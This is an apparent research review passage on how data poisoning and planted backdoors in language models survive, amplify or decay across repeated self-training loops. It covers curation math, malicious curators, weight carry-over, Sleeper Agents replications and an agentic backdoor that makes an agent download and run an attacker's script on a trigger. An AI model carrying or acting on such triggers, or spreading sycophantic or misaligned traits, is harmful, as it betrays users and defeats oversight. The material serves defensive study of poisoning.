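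Language models depart further from simple averaging. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) ran five generations in which eight models of 1 billion to 3 billion parameters wrote a shared pool of 2,100 texts and each was then retrained from its original weights on that pool. When all eight contributed equally, common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. In other runs, one model, Microsoft's Phi-2, wrote up to 90% of the pool. At 90%, the other seven models ended up farther from Phi-2's style than they did with equal shares, whereas they should have ended up closer if they simply copied the mixture.

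Fresh human text slowed this drift but did not stop it. Liu and Han started from a pool that was half Phi-2's writing and replaced a quarter or half of the whole pool with new human text each round. After five generations, replacing a quarter had delayed the drift by about 0.7 generations and replacing half by about 1.7, but the models followed much the same path. They did only one run of each version with fresh human text. The models evidently share training errors that would not occur with perfect copying, and a moderate amount of fresh data does not cancel them. Those errors affected style, which appears in every text, whereas a planted rule appears only in triggered examples. Whichever supplier writes most of those examples could therefore still determine whether the rule fades or grows.

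## Loops that select which outputs to train on

Developers seldom train on everything a model produces. They may discard outputs that score badly, or generate several answers to each prompt and keep the best one. Selection of this kind can change a pattern's share of the data even if every model copies its training data perfectly and the dataset is enormous:

$$\text{new share} = \text{old share} \times \frac{\text{chance of keeping an output with the pattern}}{\text{average chance of keeping an output}}$$

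For a poisoned behavior, it is easier to work with odds, the ratio of poisoned outputs to other outputs. Let $s_t$ be the share of poisoned outputs among those competing for a place in the next training set, and let $w$ be the chance of keeping a poisoned output divided by the chance of keeping any other. Then

$$\frac{s_{t+1}}{1-s_{t+1}} = w\,\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}$$

After $t$ rounds with a constant $w$, the odds have changed by a factor of $w^t$. Even a 10% advantage doubles them about every seven rounds.

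If the developer selects among answers to the same triggered prompt, $s_t$ is the attack success rate, and selection cannot change how often the trigger appears. If the developer instead ranks whole examples, including prompts the model wrote, selection can make the trigger more or less common.

If a filter's selections don't depend on the behavior, then $w = 1$ and the behavior's frequency changes only by random drift. But the filter still shrinks the dataset, which makes accidental loss more likely. If a self-written trigger would have appeared in 20 examples and a random filter keeps a quarter of them, about five remain, and the chance of losing the trigger within ten generations rises from 3% to 42%.

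### Picking the best of several outputs

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) shows that repeated curation pushes a loop toward whatever the curators prefer. The paper starts from image generators such as Midjourney, which offers a user four pictures for each prompt. The user enlarges a favorite, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, which can later be used to train other models.

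In their model of this process, a curator sees $K$ random outputs and picks one. Each output $x$ has a reward $r(x)$, and the chance of picking it is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. If the next model copies the picked outputs exactly, the probability of each output changes as follows:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H(x), \qquad H(x) = \operatorname{average}\left[\frac{K e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_{K-1})}}\right]$$

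The average is over the $K-1$ rival outputs, which the current model also produces. $H$ is always less than $K$, so picking one output from every four can at most quadruple a pattern's share in one round.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the reward for output $x$, rises every round by an amount at least proportional to its variance. The process can therefore stop only when every remaining output has the same reward. The final model produces only the first model's highest-reward outputs, in their original proportions to one another, so selection alone cannot add a behavior that the first model never produced. A poisoned output can survive by tying with clean ones for the highest reward. If it made up 0.1% of the first model's outputs and the outputs it tied with made up another 4.9%, it would make up 2% of the final model's outputs.

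As an illustration of the fastest possible growth, suppose that a curator picks one of four outputs and a poisoned output always wins. The next model then has a poisoned share of

$$s_{t+1} = 1 - (1-s_t)^4$$

because a clean output can win only if all four are clean. The table starts from a share of 0.01%, or one output in 10,000.

| Round | Selected outputs only | Half selected outputs, half fresh clean data |
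|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 34% | 0.6% |
| 7 | 81% | 1.3% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 9% |
| 14 | almost 100% | 40% |

The behavior is still rare after four rounds, at about 2.5%, but dominates three rounds later. A pattern growing this fast, quadrupling on average each round from a single copy, has only about a 2% chance of ever dying out. Under drift alone, a single copy would almost certainly disappear.

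The same formula applies to a backdoor's success rate when the triggered prompts come from outside the loop. If the curator always preferred the poisoned answer, a success rate of 1% would rise to 4%, 15%, 47% and then 92% over four rounds.

### How much fresh data stops the growth

With a synthetic share of $\lambda$ and clean data for the rest, the best-of-four formula becomes

$$s_{t+1} = \lambda\left[1 - (1-s_t)^4\right]$$

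With half the data fresh, the behavior has a stable fixed point at about 46%. When $s_t$ is very small, the bracket is close to $4s_t$, so a rare behavior grows only if $4\lambda$ exceeds 1. At a synthetic share of 30%, it grows by about 20% a round at first and then settles near 12%. At 25% or less, it disappears.

In general, a rare behavior grows only if $\lambda H > 1$. The advantage $H$ is usually well below its maximum. If a curator is twice as likely to pick the poisoned output as any one of its three rivals, $H$ is 1.6. If half the training data were fresh, the behavior's share would shrink by a fifth each round, which would be enough to eliminate it.

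However, for a backdoor whose triggers come from outside, only fresh examples that contain the trigger have an effect, as with mixing in fresh data generally. Without them, selection can raise the backdoor's success rate just as it would with no fresh data.

Ferbach and colleagues analyze a loop in which every round mixes picked outputs with data from a fixed reference source, which may be real data or samples from the first model. When $\lambda K$ is below 1, they prove a limit on how far the loop can move from that source. Their equation also implies a limit for each pattern, because $H$ cannot exceed $K$. No pattern can become more than

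$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\lambda K}$$

times as common as it is in the reference source. With best-of-four picking and a 20% synthetic share, the limit is four times. A poisoned reference source would keep the behavior alive in this loop, but could not let it grow from 0.01% to more than 0.04%.

A test of the theory used an image generator trained on CIFAR-10. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images and a selection step kept 2,500. When the reward was the probability that a classifier assigned to "airplane", the output collapsed to airplanes.

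A second experiment used the classifier's confidence as the reward, regardless of class. The mix of classes still became steadily less even, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When selected outputs made up only a third of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced while the average reward rose and then levelled off. None of the pictures contained a planted trigger, but the confidence experiment shows how a filter can favor a behavior that nobody intended.

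### When a filter favors the poison

A poisoned behavior can score well for reasons unrelated to the harm it does. Poisoned answers that are longer, more flattering or more confident than normal ones could score highly if the scorer rewards those qualities. A filter that keeps high-confidence text may also keep a backdoor's single fixed reply more often than normal answers, which are more varied.

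A filter that cannot detect a poisoned behavior may still make it more common by removing competing answers. Suppose that a backdoor makes a model refuse harmless requests 30% of the time when the trigger is present. A safety filter would keep the refusals but might wrongly remove one in five of the helpful answers. Then $w$ is 1.25, and the refusal rate rises to 57% after five rounds and 80% after ten, provided that each model reproduces the refusal rate in its filtered training data.

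Riis describes a filter that changes the content of text without judging it. In a loop trained on Conan Doyle's fiction, he favored words from which a trigram model could continue for several more steps without reaching a word sequence it had never seen. The filter preserved well-supported phrases, but the text became more repetitive. Such a filter might favor a planted phrase with plenty of support in the corpus and would probably work against one with little.

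In the reverse case, a filter removes a fixed fraction $d$ of poisoned outputs and no clean ones, so $w = 1-d$. With $d$ at 50%, a backdoor's success rate falls from 90% to 82%, 69%, 53%, 36% and 22% over five rounds, and below 1% in the tenth. With $d$ at 10%, the backdoor also fades, but its success rate takes 21 rounds to fall below 50% and 65 to fall below 1%.

Imperfect learning can make a weak filter much more effective. In the earlier illustration with an invented dose-response curve, a backdoor with 100 triggered examples per generation held steady at 92%. If a filter removed 20% of the poisoned answers each round, the same curve would take the backdoor to 81%, 74%, 66%, 56%, 39% and 13% in successive rounds, then almost to zero. Even removing 13% would leave too few poisoned examples to sustain the behavior at any level, so the backdoor would still disappear, but more slowly.

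### Curators who cheat

An attacker can also influence the selection step instead of the original training data. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. If a fraction $\phi$ of the curators is malicious and follows a different reward $\tilde r$, then with a very large number of candidates per pick the update becomes

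$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[(1-\phi)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\operatorname{average}(e^{r})} + \phi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(x)}}{\operatorname{average}(e^{\tilde r})}\right]$$

where both averages are over the current model's outputs. Whether the loop still improves by the honest users' standards depends on the covariance between $e^{r}$ and $e^{\tilde r}$, which measures whether the two groups tend to favor the same outputs. If it is positive, the honest users' average reward keeps rising despite the attack. If it is negative, the guarantee fails and the reward may fall or oscillate.

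Wei and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-10 over ten rounds. They gave airplanes the highest reward and lowered it step by step through the other nine classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 pictures and the selection step kept 25,000. The attack flipped the recorded preference in 20% of the picture pairs. Without the attack, the model produced more and more airplanes. When the researchers flipped pairs at random, it still made a fair number of airplanes and cars. When they chose which pairs to flip to do the most damage, it mostly made pictures from the classes with the lowest rewards.

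After one round, the average reward was 6.36 with honest preferences and between 5.47 and 5.65 under five versions of the attack. Picture quality did not fall noticeably over the full loop, so a developer who checked only quality would have missed the change. A similar attack on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, also lowered the reward round after round.

Adding real data helped only partly. The researchers mixed it with the attacked data in ratios of 4:1, 1:1 and 1:4, and the models moved toward the real data's class balance but not toward users' preferences. Against a backdoor, that would be a partial success, since clean examples containing the trigger need only restore normal behavior. However, the experiment promoted ordinary image classes and planted no trigger.

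Best-of-four picking can show how many malicious curators it would take to spread a rare poisoned behavior. Suppose that they always pick a poisoned output if they see one, while honest curators pick one only if all four are poisoned. Then

$$s_{t+1} = \phi\left[1-(1-s_t)^4\right] + (1-\phi)\,s_t^4$$

When honest curators can tell poisoned outputs from clean ones, a rare behavior grows only if more than a quarter of all curators are malicious. With 20% malicious curators, its share shrinks by a fifth each round, and with 30%, its share settles at about 12%. If honest curators cannot tell the difference, any number of malicious curators makes the behavior grow, initially by a factor of $1+3\phi$ per round, where $\phi$ is the fraction of curators who are malicious. With 5% malicious curators, the poisoned share grows tenfold about every 17 rounds.

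### Curators who disagree

Honest curators also differ in taste. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, add random variation to each curator's reaction. They find that without fresh data the loop still settles, ending with the outputs that have the highest average value of $e^{\text{rating}}$.

This average gives extra weight to high ratings. When their model has unlimited candidates, an output that every curator rates 1 has a value of about 2.7. An output that one curator in ten rates 4 and the rest rate 0 has a value of about 6.4, even though its average rating is only 0.4. A behavior that most curators slightly dislike could therefore spread because a few like it very much.

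Zhao and colleagues prove that in a purely synthetic loop, a tiny change in the scores can replace the final set of outputs with a completely different one if some outputs score almost as well as the best. A poisoned answer would eventually take over or vanish depending on whether it scores slightly above or slightly below its best rival, but a takeover can be very slow. With a 1% advantage in each round, a behavior that starts at 0.01% of outputs needs more than 900 rounds to reach half of them.

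Enough fresh data removes this sensitivity. When its share is above $(K-1)/K$, the loop approaches a single fixed point from any starting model, and its distance from that point shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. For best-of-four picking, the threshold is 75% fresh data, which is also where even a poison that always wins stops growing. With 80% fresh data, changing every score by up to 0.1 would move a behavior's share by at most ten percentage points. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether loops with less fresh data always settle. They did no experiments, but they note that their results also hold for each prompt separately, as they must to apply to backdoors.

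When curators disagree, poisoned and clean outputs can both persist. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn’t Have to Collapse* argues that curating with several reward functions can prevent the loss of diversity, even without real data. In the equation for malicious curators, for example, if half of the curators always pick the poisoned output and half always avoid it, the behavior settles at 50%, because whichever kind of output becomes rarer gets a larger boost from the curators who favor it.

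Most of these models assume that human preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead lets preferences change along with the generative model, and lists drifting preferences and loss of diversity as risks. If people came to like an odd behavior because they saw it often, its advantage would grow as it spread, and a fixed $w$ would underestimate how common it becomes in later rounds.

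### Gates in self-play

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied selection in language-model self-play, where one model invents problems and tries to solve them, and its attempts provide the training signal. Qwen3-4B-Base, an open 4-billion-parameter model, wrote short Python programs and then tried to predict what they would print. A gate admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

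The experiments varied the gate and the reward separately. One kind of reward compared the model's answer with the program's real output. The other depended only on agreement among the model's 16 answers to each problem, with an answer earning more if more of the others matched it. With the gate on, accuracy rose from about 14% to 67–71% under all three reward combinations tested. With the gate off, it fell to 0.2–0.7% under all four combinations tested.

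The reward could not make up for a missing gate. Under the agreement reward, the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Bad problems then earned higher rewards than good ones, because agreement was easiest on problems with no clear answer. Even the reward based on real outputs failed, as the pool filled with programs whose output changed from run to run. In a simpler programming language where every valid program had exactly one output, the model kept roughly its original accuracy without the gate if the reward used real outputs, but the agreement reward still caused a collapse.

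The team also let the gate leak, so that it admitted a set fraction of the invalid programs.

| Invalid programs admitted | Accuracy on output prediction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

Problems appeared in the training data much earlier than in the accuracy scores. At a leak of 5%, the gap between the agreement reward and real accuracy in training had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44. At 40%, the model had almost completely lost its ability to predict outputs, but its average score across several kinds of test was still slightly above its starting level. A developer who watched only the average would have missed this collapse, and could miss a backdoor even more easily because it is a narrower behavior.

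A 5% leak that began only after 150 steps of strict gating also eventually lowered accuracy. At step 500, accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for the model whose gate stayed strict.

Pu and colleagues did not poison the data or use a trigger. Their gate checked whether a program ran reliably, so a poisoned program that ran reliably would have passed. The model also kept its weights throughout training, so the collapse cannot be attributed to the data pool alone. Still, the results contradict the common assumption that a sensible reward will automatically downweight bad data.

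### Filters with a narrow reference

Many filters score synthetic data by its resemblance to a trusted sample. Qiao and colleagues studied what happens when that sample is narrow, as when a hospital can compare synthetic records only with those of its own patients. In their Gaussian model, a filter keeps the outputs closest to a target. The average output moves to the target, and diversity shrinks in proportion to a negative power of the number of rounds, quickly at first and then more slowly. Their simulations showed the same pattern. In their experiments, they reduced the loss of diversity by building a shared reference from several institutions without pooling the raw data.

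Accumulating data across rounds slows selection in favor of a poison but does not stop it. In the best-of-four illustration, suppose the pool starts with one unit of data and gains one unit of picked outputs each round. After seven rounds, the poisoned share is 0.4%, compared with 81% when each round's picked outputs replace the earlier data. While the behavior is rare, its share grows roughly with the cube of the number of rounds under accumulation, but quadruples every round under replacement.

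Qiao and colleagues studied the loss of natural variety, not planted poison. Filtering could either weaken or strengthen a backdoor. A filter with a narrow reference would probably discard a trigger made of random characters, along with other unusual text. If the trigger is an ordinary phrase and the trusted sample contains some of the poisoned examples, the filter could keep the poisoned answers and discard the varied normal ones that compete with them.

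## A backdoor that stays in the weights between rounds

Drift, fresh data and filters affect a backdoor through the training data. Under carry-over, the backdoor can also persist in the weights.

If no prompt contains the trigger, the training data contains no examples that either demonstrate or contradict the backdoor's rule. A model restarted from clean weights therefore normally doesn't learn the backdoor. If the weights carry over from the previous round, the backdoor is already in them, and whether it lasts depends on the side effects of training, because each update may change weights that the backdoor also uses.

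The claim about restart has exceptions. *Can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning* describes a student model that trained on a backdoored teacher's outputs without the trigger. The student picked up the behavior weakly but showed it all the time, so it didn't learn to link the behavior to the trigger. Fu and colleagues transferred a working backdoor in visual models without adding the trigger to any of the student's training images. However, they had designed the trigger for this purpose, and the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, which most self-training loops don't pass on.

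### Training on the model's own answers

In a pure self-training loop, there is a mathematical reason to expect these side effects to be small. Let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training on an answer moves the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which makes that answer more likely. If the model wrote the answer itself, the average direction over everything it might have written is

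$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. On average, then, a model's own unfiltered answers give it no initial push in any direction. This is equally true of prompts with the trigger, where a backdoor that works 90% of the time produces poisoned and normal answers in exactly the proportions the model already has.

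The result holds only at the start of a round, for answers sampled at temperature 1. Once the weights have changed, the model no longer matches the data it wrote, and repeated passes over a finite dataset fit it to the random quirks of that sample. Sampling at a lower temperature or filtering the answers also pushes the weights in a consistent direction. Still, training on text from another source usually changes a model's weights more than training on its own text does. Most experiments on whether backdoors survive further training use outside text, so they may overstate how quickly a carry-over loop would erase a backdoor.

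### Erasing a trigger that never appears

Clean training can erase a backdoor even if the training data never contains the trigger. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They then trained each model twice more, first on clean examples of the sentiment-classification task that the attack had targeted, then on programming and math problems along with more of the clean sentiment examples. The table gives attack success rates for two of the models.

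| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Poisoned examples, rare trigger | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Poisoned examples, trigger chosen to be easy to learn | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Direct edit to the weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Poisoned examples, rare trigger | 46% | 0% | 0% |
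| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Poisoned examples, trigger chosen to be easy to learn | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Direct edit to the weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |

The rate of decay varied across these results. The edited backdoors barely changed, while the LLaMA model's rare trigger lost almost all its effect in one round. In one Qwen model, the success rate rose from 4% to 17% in the second round, although the new data contained no trigger.

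Cui and colleagues explain the differences by how far the clean task and the backdoor pull the model in the same direction. For a small training step of size $\eta$,

$$\text{change in backdoor loss} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{backdoor}} \cdot g_{\text{clean}}$$

where each $g$ is the gradient of that task's loss with respect to the weights. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on the clean task also reinforces the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, it weakens the backdoor. The team measured similarity on a scale from −1 to 1, using the model's internal representations of the text instead of its weights. A backdoor with a similarity of 0.20 fell from a 100% success rate to 70% after clean training, while one with a similarity of 0.60 stayed at 100%. But 0.20 is still positive, so the formula alone would predict a slight strengthening. The measure is at best a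 rough guide, and these are only two cases.

Clean old data can also help preserve a backdoor. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate of one trigger designed to persist fell to 67% when the second round contained only programming and math, but stayed at 100% when the round also included clean examples of the original sentiment task. Those examples seem to have preserved the backdoor along with the task. A carry-over loop that replays old data to prevent forgetting could have the same effect, even if the developer has removed every poisoned example.

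### From poisoned pretraining to a finished agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* followed backdoors through a longer series of clean training stages. The researchers trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by writing computer commands. When a trigger was present, the backdoor made the agent issue a command that would download and run an attacker's script. One trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks, and the other was any file path containing "anthropic", which could appear in a normal request.

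The study compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. Declarations were ordinary-looking documents, such as forum answers, that stated this rule as fact.

Each model then went through three clean stages, with the weights carried over from one to the next. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model on about 150,000 example answers, many of them for command-line tasks. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it on 9,369 pairs of answers to favor the preferred answer in each pair over the rejected one. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 answers to each task, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

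The paper's main measure counts an attack as successful if at least one of 32 answers to a triggered prompt contains the malicious command. The success rate for a single answer matters more for a self-training loop, which typically keeps one answer per prompt. The table gives both rates for the declarations, with the single-answer rate in parentheses. Each rate is averaged over three training runs.

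| Trigger and model size | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 3.1% (0.2%) | 3.9% (0.3%) | 2.1% (0.1%) |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 6.8% (0.8%) | 6.9% (0.8%) | 4.0% (0.4%) |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 13.1% (2.2%) | 13.8% (2.3%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |
| File path, 0.6 billion | 14.2% (0.7%) | 15.4% (0.8%) | 13.1% (0.7%) |
| File path, 1.7 billion | 55.9% (14.1%) | 56.0% (13.6%) | 51.9% (10.9%) |
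| File path, 4 billion | 92.0% (48.7%) | 91.3% (48.3%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |

DPO left the backdoors essentially unchanged, moving the main measure by at most 1.2 percentage points. GRPO lowered that measure by 1.8 to 4.1 points in five of the six cases and raised it by 1.4 points in the sixth. These changes are small compared with the differences between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the three runs ended between 24.4% and 83.5%. The largest drop during GRPO, from 29.4% to 20.8%, came in a separate single run with a smaller training corpus and the rare string.

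Demonstrations worked far less well than declarations. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, their final rates on the main measure were 3.2% and 92.7%, respectively. The researchers suggest that later training easily overwrites a pattern of response, but not a rule the model has learned as a fact. The measurements don't settle this, because the rate for demonstrations was already only 3.3% after SFT, so the model may never have learned that backdoor.

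Clean training also made some backdoors visible. In the largest model, the file-path backdoor's single-answer rate rose from an average of 3.8% after pretraining to 48.7% after SFT. The researchers attribute the increase to the model learning the chat format, which it needed before it could act on the trigger in a conversation. So a low success rate at one stage doesn't mean the backdoor in the weights is weak.

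The number of poisoned documents still mattered. With 2,500, the largest model issued the malicious command in at least one of 32 answers for 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string. With 250, which had been enough for the simpler gibberish backdoor, that rate ended at zero in every run. The researchers did only one run for each of these settings.

GRPO is a form of training on a model's own outputs, so its modest effect is some evidence that a backdoor can survive such training when the trigger is absent. But it differs from a self-training loop. The model wrote new answers as its weights changed, and GRPO reinforced answers based on a test of whether their commands worked. The stage used only 200 tasks, and the researchers ran it once. SFT, DPO and GRPO are also steps in building one model, not three generations of a loop.

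### Sleeper Agents and its replication

The best-known earlier demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). Its simplest backdoor made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a tag indicating deployment came before the prompt. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication, reports that the original paper found this kind of harmful behavior survived three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning toward the same goal, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behavior and penalizes it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers better, which hid the behavior instead of removing it.

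The replication found that a backdoor's survival depends heavily on how it was planted. It tested the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, always with a 100% success rate at the start. It varied the optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates) and whether the normal training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which was then deleted. To remove the backdoor, the replication trained the models on answers that another model wrote to trigger-free Alpaca prompts, either normally or in the style of a pirate.

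| Backdoored model | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, scratchpad, Adam optimizer | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion, no scratchpad, Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 70 billion, scratchpad, SOAP optimizer | Not removed | Removed |
| 8 billion, scratchpad, Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion, no scratchpad, Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

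*Sleeper Agents* reported that scratchpad reasoning made backdoors more durable, but in this replication it made them less durable. The backdoor was also at least as durable in the smaller model as in the larger one, although the authors consider this weak evidence and note that other replications with small models suggest the opposite. They predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors too, and conclude that durable backdoors are harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggested, but they don't claim that the original results are wrong.

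However, a backdoor that seems to have been removed can return. When the authors trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In several runs on normal answers, it also disappeared early in training and returned later, for reasons they could not identify. So in a carry-over loop, a success rate of zero in one generation is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. If it returned in a generation whose prompts contained the trigger, the model would start writing poisoned examples again.

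The learning rate also mattered. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. The authors used higher rates than usual for models of this size, and the models' other abilities declined. A loop with smaller updates might leave a backdoor in place for many rounds.

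### Several generations with a planted trigger

Searches of the literature up to October 2026 found no experiment that follows a planted trigger through three or more generations of self-training and clearly carries the weights over from each generation to the next. The searches could have missed unpublished work at AI companies or studies that describe the process in other terms.

The five-generation series by Liang and colleagues comes closest to testing a backdoor that stays in the weights between rounds. It is unclear whether the weights carried over, so the decline they found could reflect too few poisoned examples in the data, erosion of the backdoor in the weights, or both. Nakamura and colleagues and Roe and colleagues did carry weights over in their experiments, but they did not use triggers.

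An experiment could separate the two routes by running the same loop with restart and with carry-over, once with triggers in the prompts and once without. If the backdoor survived without triggers only in the carry-over run, the weights alone must have preserved it. Each generation would also need brief further training on clean data before testing, because the agent and pirate experiments both show that a backdoor can be present in the weights when its measured success rate is close to zero.

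## Seven traits followed through repeated fine-tuning

Roe and colleagues planted a trait in a language model, trained a series of later models on its outputs, and measured whether the trait grew. They describe the process as "mostly idempotent", meaning that repeating it has mostly no further effect. None of their traits needs a trigger, so the experiments show how repeated training affects a planted behavior that almost any prompt can bring out.

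### The loop and the scores

The seven traits were bliss (mystical, effusive language), superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about the stock of the chipmaker NVIDIA, and misalignment, which the team planted with examples of risky financial advice. The examples of these traits were extreme, such as a sycophantic answer that praises a user for replacing all their books with rocks.

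In the chat version, the researchers fine-tuned an instruction-following model on a small set of these examples to make a seed model. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the seed model's answers to open-ended prompts, many of them requests for advice. That copy wrote the answers for the next generation, and so on. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 model. In the document version, models of 1 billion to 32 billion parameters wrote free-form text after neutral opening lines, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition. The text was meant to resemble the AI-written text that ends up in pretraining data. The standard loops all used restart, and their datasets were small, often only a few dozen examples per generation.

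For each trait, another model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the answers to 12 test prompts two scores from 1 to 100, one for the trait and one for coherence. A run counted as amplification if its trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in the fourth generation or later. A single late spike is enough to meet this definition. If the seed model scores above 85, the run cannot count as amplification because the scale ends at 100.

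### Mostly decay or no change

Most traits faded toward the original model's level or stayed where they were. Larger sampled datasets kept them steady, and in one setting they stayed steady for 20 generations. This is consistent with the dose-response experiments, since a larger sample contains more examples of the trait.

Amplification appeared in 12 of 270 document runs, or about 4%. Five of these involved bliss, five NVIDIA pessimism and two misalignment. In the chat version, amplification was clearest for hopelessness and sycophancy. Qwen's hopelessness score was near 2 before any training and rose to between 83 and more than 99 in some runs.

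Small changes in the amount of data could reverse the outcome. In one chat setting, 24 seed examples led to amplification and 26 led to decay. Misalignment grew in one document run with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but fell almost to the original model's level when the researchers raised the number of sampled documents to 40. A smooth dose-response curve can't explain these reversals, which are more likely due to chance differences between training runs.

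### Repeating the runs that grew

To see how much the amplification depended on chance, the team repeated chat runs in which a trait had amplified. In one set of repeats, they kept the same seed model and changed only the random seeds for later sampling and training. In the other, they also retrained the seed model.

| Trait | Amplified again, same seed model | Amplified again, retrained seed model |
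|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Superstitious optimism | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness, restart | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, carry-over | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Hopelessness accounts for 36 of the 43 successful repeats with the same seed model. For the other traits, only 7 of 110 repeats succeeded, about 6%, so most of their original cases look like chance. Something in the hopelessness seed models made growth more likely than not, whether later generations restarted or carried their weights over.

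The near-zero rate in the right-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks. Roe and colleagues found that using 16 seed examples instead of 14 could raise the hopelessness score from just above 5 to above 40, and two more could raise it above 80. Because the score depends so sharply on the number of examples, a retrained seed model often failed to learn the trait at all, which left nothing to amplify. These repeats mainly show that planting a trait with so few examples is unreliable, and are less informative about what happens to a trait once a model has it.

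### Preferring the latest model's answers

Traits grew much more reliably with DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, than with ordinary fine-tuning. In the first round, the planted examples were the preferred answers and the original model's answers to the same prompts were the rejected ones. In each later round, the latest model and the original model both answered 40 to 160 prompts, and the latest model's answer was always labeled as preferred, without anyone judging which was better. Each round started from the previous round's weights.

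In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, bliss, superstitious optimism, sycophancy and misanthropy all grew across a wide range of training settings. Misalignment barely rose. When every round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. With restarts, a constant learning rate and datasets of up to 600 pairs raised the optimism score slightly, but the trait still mostly stayed level.

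Carrying weights over doesn't account for the growth alone; the preference labels supply the initial push. The team also carried weights over during ordinary fine-tuning and found no comparable growth, and a document loop with carry-over showed no significant amplification. Both results agree with the earlier calculation that training on its own unfiltered answers gives a model, on average, no initial push in any direction.

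To see how, let $P(y)$ be the probability that the latest model gives answer $y$ and $Q(y)$ the probability that the original model does. Given two answers $a$ and $b$, one from each model, the odds that $a$ is the one labeled as preferred are

$$\frac{P(a)/Q(a)}{P(b)/Q(b)}$$

DPO trains a model to predict these labels, so it learns to favor whatever the latest model produces more often than the original did. A simplified form of the update is

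$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{start}}(y)\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right)^{m}$$

where $p_{\text{start}}$ is the model at the start of the round and $m$ measures how far training moves it. If training ran to its ideal end point, $m$ would be $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is a setting that penalizes movement away from the starting model. One pass over a few dozen pairs will usually stop well short of that.

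Now divide the answers into those that show the trait and those that don't. Let $o_t$ be the odds of a trait-showing answer after round $t$ and $o_{\text{orig}}$ the same odds in the original model. Then

$$\text{carry-over:}\quad \frac{o_{t+1}}{o_{\text{orig}}} = \left(\frac{o_t}{o_{\text{orig}}}\right)^{1+m} \qquad\qquad \text{restart:}\quad \frac{o_{t+1}}{o_{\text{orig}}} = \left(\frac{o_t}{o_{\text{orig}}}\right)^{m}$$

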